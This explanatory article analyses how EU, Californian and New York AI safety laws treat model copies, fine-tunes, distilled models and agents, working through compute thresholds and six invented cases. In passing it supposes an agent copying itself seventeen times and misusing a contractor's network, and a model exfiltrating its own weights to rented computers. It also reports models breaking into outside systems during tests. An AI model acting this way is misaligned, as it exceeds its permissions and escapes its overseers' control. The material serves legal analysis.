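# Which AI copies, fine-tunes and agents do safety obligations cover?

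## What are copies, fine-tunes and agents, and why does the law need to tell them apart?

AI safety laws put duties on the companies that develop, sell or use AI. A company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, document how it trained the model, publish a plan for managing severe risks, or report serious incidents to an authority. Lawmakers also have to say which AI each duty covers, which is harder than it would be for a car that leaves the factory once with a number on its chassis. The core of an AI product is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can copy it at almost no cost, alter it, connect it to other software and run it in several countries at once. Any of these steps may bring in another company, and each time someone has to decide whether the duty still applies and who now owes it.

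### Weights, copies and instances

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

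All of that spending goes into producing the weights. Anyone with the weights, some fairly standard software and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A few developers publish their weights for download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a conference of researchers, companies and officials, downstream users can use and modify such models without restriction.

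A copy is a duplicate of the weights, wherever it is stored. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The copy does nothing until an operator loads it onto chips and starts an instance, meaning one running process or conversation. Thousands of instances can run from one copy. They share its weights but differ in what their users have typed and in the operator's instructions. Talking to an instance does not normally change the weights.

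Physical location doesn't help much to tell instances apart. A single conversation may move between chips in data centres on different continents, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on AI liability.

### Fine-tunes and other derivatives

A fine-tune is an existing model that someone has trained further, usually on far less data than the original training used. A hospital supplier, for example, might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. The extra training can shift all the weights slightly, or the supplier can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a study of public model collections, found that about half the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, used adapters, while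 derivatives of newer generative models overwhelmingly do. Adapters matter for any rule about "the model" because a firm can publish an adapter file that contains none of the original developer's weights and is useless without them.

Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight with less precision. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen, for example, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. The compressed model usually behaves much like its parent, though hardly any number in the file is the same. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, so the merged model has more than one parent, possibly from different companies.

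In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The student is usually smaller and may have a quite different internal design. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples to improve a student that had already been pre-trained. They also note that distillation can spread the abilities of closed models, since it requires only the teacher's outputs, not access to its weights. Comparing the two models' files would reveal no shared weights.

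Altered copies of models are common. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and traced which models were derived from which. One language model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from it, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization, and only two of those eighteen had derivatives of their own. Derivatives also account for a good share of downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, fine-tunes account for 21% of downloads, models with continued pre-training for 16% and quantized models for 4%. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been through at least two rounds of alteration.

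These family trees are built from labels that uploaders supply, so they omit any derivative whose uploader doesn't name its parent model. They also omit fine-tunes that firms keep on their own servers and never upload to Hugging Face. The true families are therefore larger than the documented ones, by an unknown amount.

### Agents

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make a usable product, a developer adds other components, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. The model and these components together form an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface and other software.

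An agent is a model joined to tools so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision. The code that joins them, called scaffolding, runs in a loop. It gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as a web browser, a file store and a payment account. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it. The scaffolding carries out that step, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A developer can build an agent without changing any of the model's weights, yet the resulting product can delete files or spend money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act and directly affect surrounding systems.

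Agents are also hard to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose assistant, asked to speed up a slow internet connection, starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The original assistant and its seventeen copies are one AI if counted by weights and eighteen if counted by instances. It is also not obvious whether copying the weights alone yields "the same" agent, or whether the copy must include the standing instructions or the entire conversation so far. Arbel and colleagues separate thin identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which distinguishes one agent with its own stable goals from another.

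### Measuring a model by its training

Lawmakers who want the strictest duties to fall only on the most powerful models need some way of picking those models out, and several have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. For a typical large language model there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt:

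C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce its output, and about four more operations to calculate how that weight should change.

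The Commission works through a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is just under 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which the guidelines treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, its strictest class, above 10^25 FLOP, which is more than a hundred times as much compute.

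The formula suits "dense" models, which use every weight to process every token. Many large models now activate only a fraction of their weights at a time, and the formula overestimates their compute if P counts all the weights. A developer can also multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed achieved. If 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, the total is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula gives the same figure for a dense model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

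Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Copying a model's weights takes no training compute, and fine-tuning adds only a little. When developers merge models, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them, but when they distill one model into another, it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A student model may therefore have much of the teacher's capability but only a small fraction of its counted compute.

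### What a duty attaches to

Every legal duty binds some person or company. Laws differ in what triggers the duty, so it helps to distinguish between a model, a system, a service and a person, even though statutes often mix them.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI mostly apply at the level of the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model's provider must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, from the start of pre-training and through later changes. Such a law needs a test for when altered weights count as a different model with a different provider. The test in the EU's guidelines is whether the alteration used more than a third of the original training compute.

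A company that builds a general-purpose model into its own product and sells that product in the EU becomes the provider of a system, and the Act sets separate duties for system providers. The same weights may be used in a homework helper and a tool for screening job applicants, and the two products can carry very different obligations. System duties handle this difference well, but they are less useful for a bare copy of the weights on a disk, which is not yet part of any system.

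A duty on a service applies to the activity of offering AI to users. For example, a rule might require anyone who runs a public chatbot to tell people they are talking to a machine. The operator would have to comply regardless of whose model the chatbot uses, but the rule would not cover a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

A duty can also depend on the type of company. California's SB 53 requires certain "frontier developers" to publish a framework that describes how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The regulator then knows which company is responsible. But the duty stays with that company when the model's weights pass to someone else, and the law may not cover the new holder.

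### Six cases

Six cases illustrate these differences. All start from one model, made by a large Californian company, with the trillion parameters and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute worked out above. All the firms are invented.

1. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and a customer uses an instance through the developer's own interface. The weights never leave the company. Do its duties arise once, for the model, or does each service it offers bring duties of its own?

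2. A bank licenses the weights and runs an unmodified copy on its own servers. The numbers are identical to those in case 1, but the developer can no longer see what the copy is doing or switch it off. Does the developer still owe the duties for this copy, or does the bank take some of them over?

3. Another firm fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own data. By the formula this takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, one part in 20,000 of the original training. Is the result a new model with a new provider? And does the answer change if that small amount of training happens to remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests?

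4. A competitor collects the model's answers through the public interface and distils them into a much smaller model. It has copied no weights, and its own training compute may be far below any legal threshold. Does the small model inherit any obligation from the large one, and could anybody prove the connection if the competitor denied it?

5. A firm in Singapore builds a purchasing agent on the model, which it reaches through the developer's interface. A customer sets the agent to work, and it opens accounts and places orders in Germany. When an order causes harm, does the Californian developer answer for it, or the Singaporean builder, or the customer? Which country's rules apply? There is also the practical matter of how a German seller would find out which agent it had dealt with and who was behind it.

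6. A copy of the weights gets out without anyone's permission. A thief may have taken it, or the model may have sent it out itself, while running as an agent with access to the developer's machines. The European Commission mentions both possibilities in its guidelines, under the name "(self-)exfiltration". File for file, the copy is the same as the bank's in case 2, except that no one has agreed to be responsible for it. What does the developer still owe once the copy is beyond its reach? A thief is at least a person on whom a duty could fall. If the model made the copy and is running it on rented computers, is there anyone else?

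## When does EU law treat an altered model as a new one?

The AI Act does not set conditions for when an altered model counts as a new one. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law) states only that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The European Commission tried to supply the missing conditions in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

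The answer depends almost entirely on who altered the model. If the original developer did, the Commission will treat the result as the same model, however extensive the changes. If another firm did, the result can count as a new model with a new provider, but in practice only after an enormous amount of further training.

### The provider's own versions

The Commission dates the start of a model's lifecycle to its large pre-training run. Anything the provider then does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether it happens before release or years after. The Commission takes this approach because developers repeatedly distil, quantize and merge their own models, which makes it hard to say when one model ends and another begins.

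The provider's duties therefore cover every version of the model. The provider must keep its documentation current for all of them. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Californian developer in the six cases might release a version for programmers, a compressed version for cheaper hardware and an update with more recent knowledge. Its existing duties would cover all three, and none would create a new set of duties.

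The provider's later training also counts towards the model's total compute. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and a year later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep track of their models' total compute.

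The European Commission first proposed a different rule. Its working paper from April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), said that a provider's own modifications could also produce a "distinct model" if they used more than a third of the compute that puts a model into the relevant class. Smaller modifications produced only a "model version". For the basic duties, the threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because the draft classed models as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. For the systemic-risk duties, it was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, above which the Commission would have presumed a significant change in systemic risk.

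Suppose the Californian developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4% of the original training compute, to teach its model to work through long programming tasks. Under the draft, this would have created a distinct model that needed separate documentation, a training data summary and a risk assessment of its own. Under the final text, the developer updates its existing documents instead. The law firm Orrick compared the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025) and described the change in similar terms, saying that the provider's own later development never creates a new model and that the compute threshold now applies only to downstream actors.

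The final text makes risk assessment continuous, while under the draft a new version only "may" have warranted a new assessment, so the final text is not clearly more lenient.

 What the final text lacks is a fixed point at which the provider has to start again with a separate record.

The broad idea of a lifecycle also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this later date to those models throughout their lifecycle. Combined with the same-model rule, this seems to mean that a version released in 2026 gets the later deadline if it descends from an old enough pre-training run. The provider of an equally capable model from a newer pre-training run would have to comply from the day of release.

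### When another firm alters the model

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For this test, the Commission drew on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

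Nobody can read significance off a file of weights, so the Commission added a number. A modification meets its "indicative criterion" if the compute used for it is more than a third of the compute that went into the original model:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × P × D makes this easier to picture. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters P as it was, so the 6 and the P cancel:

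C_mod / C_orig ≈ D_mod / D_orig

For a dense model, then, a modifier passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The Californian developer used 20 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 6.7 trillion. The firm in case 3 used one billion and would have to train on more than 6,600 times as much to reach it.

It is less clear how strictly to apply the one-third compute threshold, because the European Commission describes it differently in different places. Its guidelines treat the threshold as an indication and insist that each case needs its own assessment. Its published answers to frequent questions are more definite, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*,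 gives no number and only distinguishes significant modifications from minor changes.

The difference matters for case 3. If a billion tokens of training happen to remove the model's refusals, one can argue under the guidelines that the firm has significantly changed the model's systemic risk, which is part of the legal test. Under the blunter wording of the published answers, that argument fails because the training uses so little compute. The argument is probably still open, since the guidelines are the fuller text and the one the Commission formally approved, but a firm that relied on the published answers could reasonably feel misled.

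It also matters who modified the model. In a footnote, the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor, and gives the example of fine-tuning through an API, the interface by which customers' software reaches a model on the developer's servers. The customer uploads training examples, but the training runs on the developer's servers and the altered weights stay there. By the footnote's logic, the developer may count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data. The change would then be part of the lifecycle of the developer's own model, and the one-third rule would not apply. A firm that runs the same training with the same data on its own copy of the weights is a downstream modifier.

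Control of the weights is a sensible factor to consider, because whoever has the weights can test the altered model and withdraw it. But it is only one factor, and the Commission gives no others.

### When nobody knows the original figure

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for the model's class. For a model with systemic risk that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, and for any other general-purpose model a third of 10^23. The gap between the two methods can be very wide:

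| Compute of the original model | Threshold if the modifier knows it | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 20 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk (the six cases) | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 50 |

A firm might use 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune the largest of these models. If it knows how much compute the original model's training took, it has used 5% of that figure and is well below the threshold. If it doesn't know, it has used three times the threshold that then applies and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. Two firms could therefore do identical work on identical weights and have quite different duties because only one of them knew the original figure.

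The information that providers must disclose under the Act may not close the gap. The European Commission's published answers say that the documentation for authorities includes computational resources. They describe the separate documentation for downstream firms as covering the model's architecture, its parameters, and the type and origin of its training data, but don't mention compute. A downstream firm might therefore learn P without learning D.

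A modifier doesn't need an exact figure for the original model's training compute. If a fine-tune used 10^25 FLOP, the modifier only needs good grounds to believe that the original took more than 3 × 10^25, which would put the fine-tune at less than a third of the original. The fallback gives modifiers of very large models a strong reason to make such an estimate. The Commission allows providers a 30% error in estimates of their own compute, so it would be odd to demand more precision from an outsider. However, the Commission has not explained what would count as a reasonable attempt at an estimate.

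### Chains of modifiers

Suppose three firms alter the model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one after another. Each trains it further with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% of the original compute, and passes its version on. Together they add 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 60% of the original compute. Has any of them become a provider?

Apparently none of the firms meets the one-third test, if they know the original model's compute. The test compares the compute of a modification with that of the original model, and each firm has made one modification of 20%. Nothing in the guidelines adds one firm's modification to another's for this test. The Commission's annex on counting compute does have an adding-up rule, but for deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. When a developer starts from existing weights, the compute behind those weights counts towards the resulting model's cumulative total, so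 the third firm's model has a total of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Counting earlier modifications as part of the original model might even make it easier for a later firm to stay below the threshold. If the third firm's "original model" is the one it received, whose cumulative total has already grown to 2.8 × 10^26, its share is about 14% instead of 20%. But if the firms cannot know or estimate the original figure, all three are providers, because each has used twelve times the fallback threshold.

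Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) raises the related problem of a single firm that modifies a model repeatedly. The guidelines don't settle whether its rounds of modification should be counted together. Orrick thinks they might be, given how the Commission treats lifecycles and cumulative compute elsewhere, and advises firms to keep a running count. The argument for counting them together is good for one firm, which could otherwise split a large training run into three and avoid the duties, but much weaker for separate firms. Adding up their work would make the second firm in the chain a provider, at a combined 40%, because of training that another firm had already done.

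The Commission could still apply the legal test instead and find that a firm in the chain had made a significant change, regardless of how much compute the firm used. It would then have to decide which firm's change was significant, and whether to compare the result with the original model or with the version that firm received.

### Distillation and synthetic data

The competitor in case 4 has only collected the Californian model's answers and hasn't altered the model, so it is hard to call it a modifier. Its obligations, if any, depend on its own small model and the compute used to build it.

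If the small model has 10 billion parameters and the competitor pre-trained it on 2 trillion tokens, pre-training took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training it on a billion tokens of collected answers takes another 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The Commission's cumulative count for the systemic-risk threshold also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. Generating a billion tokens with a trillion-parameter teacher takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

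The sum is still only about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which excludes the teacher's own 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If someone had published the answers as an open dataset, the compute used to generate them would not count either, because the Commission considers that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

On these figures, the competitor is the provider of a general-purpose model and has the basic duties if it places the model on the EU market. Its training compute is about one-eightieth of the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. If it had started from someone else's small model of the same size, it would have added less than 2% to that model's training compute and would not meet the criterion for a new provider. It inherits no duty from the Californian developer in either case.

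The Commission can also place a model that falls below the compute threshold in the strictest class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A student model that matched its teacher's capabilities would be a natural candidate, but the Commission would first have to know about it.

### What a new provider owes, and who answers below the line

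A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the data it used for the modification. A modifier from outside the EU may also need to appoint a representative in the EU.

If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier's duties are much heavier. The Commission presumes that the modified model has the same class of capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Nothing in the guidelines limits these duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how they could be limited that way. Although a firm can describe its added training data separately, it can only test a fine-tune for dangerous abilities together with the model underneath.

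Most modifiers will never reach the threshold, and the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for modifications below it. Orrick thinks this implicitly suggests that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the licensee markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. It argues that the Act's transparency aims could fail if nobody had to update the documentation, because a model fine-tuned on new data can have different biases and risks.

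The Commission's reasons give some support to Orrick's reading. The Commission justifies the heavier duties for large modifications by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the systemic risk. That implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should allow for them in its own assessment. But the Commission defines the lifecycle as development by the provider or on its behalf, and it expressly treats modifications by other actors separately. It is therefore unclear whether a small fine-tune by an unrelated firm, which does not count as a new provider's model, is part of the original provider's model.

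Even if the original provider is responsible, it may not know how its model has been changed, because the Act does not oblige downstream modifiers to tell it. Orrick proposes licences that require modifiers to report their changes, let the provider audit them, restrict what they may change and make them cover any resulting fines. Such terms could work for the bank in case 2, which has signed a licence. They would be much less useful for open-weight models that anyone can download, and heavy restrictions could disqualify a provider from the Act's open-source exemption.

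### The reasons for the one-third rule

The European Commission had in mind the many small firms that might fine-tune a model. Each has to work out whether it has become a provider, so the test must be easy to apply. Compute is a single number that most developers can estimate. In its published answers, the Commission says it wants most fine-tuning to stay free of provider duties so that developers can build on existing models.

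It also gives a reason for using a relative threshold. Training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. Under a fixed limit, modifiers of large models would reach the threshold with less added data, while a fraction of the original compute treats equal amounts of added data roughly alike. Someone who has used a third of the original compute has also probably used a lot of new data, which the copyright policy and the public summary are meant to cover.

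These are decent arguments for the documentation duties. They fit the safety duties less well, because the Act's own threshold for systemic risk is an absolute amount of compute. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP must meet all the systemic-risk duties. A company that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to alter a model trained with 2 × 10^26 has used more than five times as much compute and started from a more capable model, yet the criterion does not make it a provider. It is hard to believe that the second company's work needs less checking than the first's.

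The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and that few current modifications may meet the criterion. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" because it expects more firms to become providers as they use more compute to modify models. The rule's weak point is its assumption that modifications below the one-third compute threshold have only small effects. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals is an obvious test of that assumption.

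### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can withdraw or amend the guidelines when experience calls for it, but it does not seem to have done so yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for their publication, 28 April and 18 July 2026. The year is more likely a mistake than a sign of a new edition, because the law firm describes the same 10^23 criterion and the Commission's publication page is dated 18 July 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but, according to Mayer Brown, did not change the line between original and modified models.

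The larger change came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate complaints channel for firms that build systems on someone else's model. They can use it if, for example, the model's provider withholds documentation it owes them.

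The first known use of the powers was a round of requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents model providers before the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

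In Mondaq's account, none of this required the Commission to decide whether an altered model was a new one. The question could come up soon if a company that received a request for a training summary replied that it had only fine-tuned another firm's model and was not a provider. The Commission would then have to apply the one-third rule to a real case.

Whether an altered model counts as a new one would matter even more in a recall. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, wrote that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection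 with specific incidents. He also noted that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

An order to recall a model could cover every version its provider had released, because the lifecycle rule treats them all as the same model. It is harder to say how the order would apply to a hospital supplier's small fine-tune of that model. The fine-tune has no new provider to whom the Commission could address a separate order, and the original provider may be unable to get it back.

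## How do US, Chinese and South Korean rules draw the line around a model?

The EU first determines whether a model is covered, then who its provider is. The American states that regulate the most powerful models instead cover companies that have carried out a very large training run. None of their laws has a counterpart to the EU's one-third rule, so they don't directly address cases where one firm trains another firm's model a little further. China mostly regulates the service a company offers to the public, whichever model it uses. South Korea has a compute threshold like the American one, but also puts duties on companies that build other people's AI into their products.

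### California's training threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, builds each definition on the one before. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

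Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law without facing that penalty.

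The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Californian developer in the six cases is just above the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training after pre-training also counts toward the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights based on how well it does. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model even though pre-training alone fell short. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), warns developers that New York's law, which copies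 the Californian definition almost word for word, has the same effect. SB 53 may also cover a developer before it reaches the threshold, because the law includes a person who has begun a training run and "intends to use" enough computing power.

### Does a fine-tuner inherit the original compute?

This is straightforward when one company does all the training. In case 3, another firm fine-tunes the Californian model with 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the original training counts, the total is still about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the firm has trained a frontier model. If only the firm's own training counts, it has used about 1/17,000 of the threshold.

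The definition of a frontier model points towards the larger figure, because it includes compute from the original training run and from any later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative over initial training and later fine-tuning. According to an article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and security, the statute also seems to make a downstream firm count the compute used to train the model it fine-tunes.

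*Lawfare* finds the result awkward and gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know whether it did, and a regulator would have the same difficulty, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

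The text of SB 53 offers a good argument against inheritance, though. Training a frontier model makes someone a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" computing power that meets the threshold for that model. Airbnb would have used only a tiny amount, and Alibaba the rest. *Lawfare* also supports its reading by quoting the words "pre-training, fine-tuning", which do not appear in the definition as enacted.

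Counting only a firm's own training is the better reading, at least when the firm has no connection with the original developer, but the argument for it isn't conclusive. The same clause refers back to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which include the original training run, so a lawyer could argue that the person's compute must be counted in the same way. But that would make the words about what the person has used nearly redundant. It would also make the law cover anyone who spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the California Legislature's declared aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

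On that reading, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. For the trillion-parameter model in the six cases, that means training on about 16.7 trillion tokens, compared with 6.7 trillion under the EU's one-third rule.

A fine-tune could also fall outside the statute if a firm trained it so narrowly that it was no longer "designed for generality of output", and so no longer a foundation model. A customer service bot is a plausible example, but such a bot usually keeps most of the general abilities of the model it was built on, and the statute doesn't specify whether the original design or the new one counts.

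California has no regulator that can settle these points. Lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill's last amendments. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The inheritance question is hard to answer in advance and hard for outsiders to verify, so it would be an obvious subject for the first recommendations. Only a court can decide it until the Legislature acts on those recommendations.

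### Substantially modified versions

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

The statute gives no threshold for "substantially". Each large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides when its models have changed enough to count. One company could use added compute and another the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The developer must follow its framework or risk a penalty, but the law sets no minimum standard for the method. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so for them the word has no definition.

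This is more flexible than the EU's treatment of a provider's own versions, but stricter in one respect, because a substantial change requires a new public report instead of an update to the existing documents. If a company's framework counted removing refusals as a substantial change, the company could have to publish a new report after fine-tuning its model to remove them, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

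SB 53 seems unlikely to hold the original developer responsible when an unaffiliated firm modifies its model. The duty to publish a report arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Only the hospital supplier makes its fine-tune available, so if the supplier isn't a frontier developer, nobody has to publish a report on it. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the blog *Out of Control*, argues that the bill does appear to hold the original developer responsible. It proposes a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted text doesn't include it.

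The result is clearer for the bank in case 2. Under SB 53, deployment includes making a model available for copying, so the developer deploys the model when it licenses the weights to the bank, and must have its report ready by then. The bank has no obligations under SB 53 because it hasn't trained anything. The developer must still report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", which can reasonably include an unmodified copy on the bank's servers. But the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 doesn't require the bank to tell the developer about it.

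### New York and distilled models

Of the three states, only New York's legislature passed a rule on distillation, and it repealed the rule before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027.

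The first version, as published by the New York State Senate, had two kinds of frontier model. The first kind was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, and itself cost more than $5 million in compute. The definition of distillation covered any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

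The rule was a serious attempt to address the problem in case 4, but it would have missed the student model. Training that model took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 83,000 chip-hours on the chips from the first section, which perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $170,000. The competitor could have spent about thirty times as much without exceeding the $5 million limit.

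The definition had other gaps. It did not cover a student of a student, because the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind. It might also not have covered a student trained by reinforcement learning, with the teacher only scoring its answers, since that is arguably not a supervised technique. A regulator would also have had to show that the student's capabilities were similar or equivalent to the teacher's, but the definition included no test for measuring them. The Act's duties also fell only on "large developers", which must have spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so they would not have applied to a firm that only distilled models cheaply.

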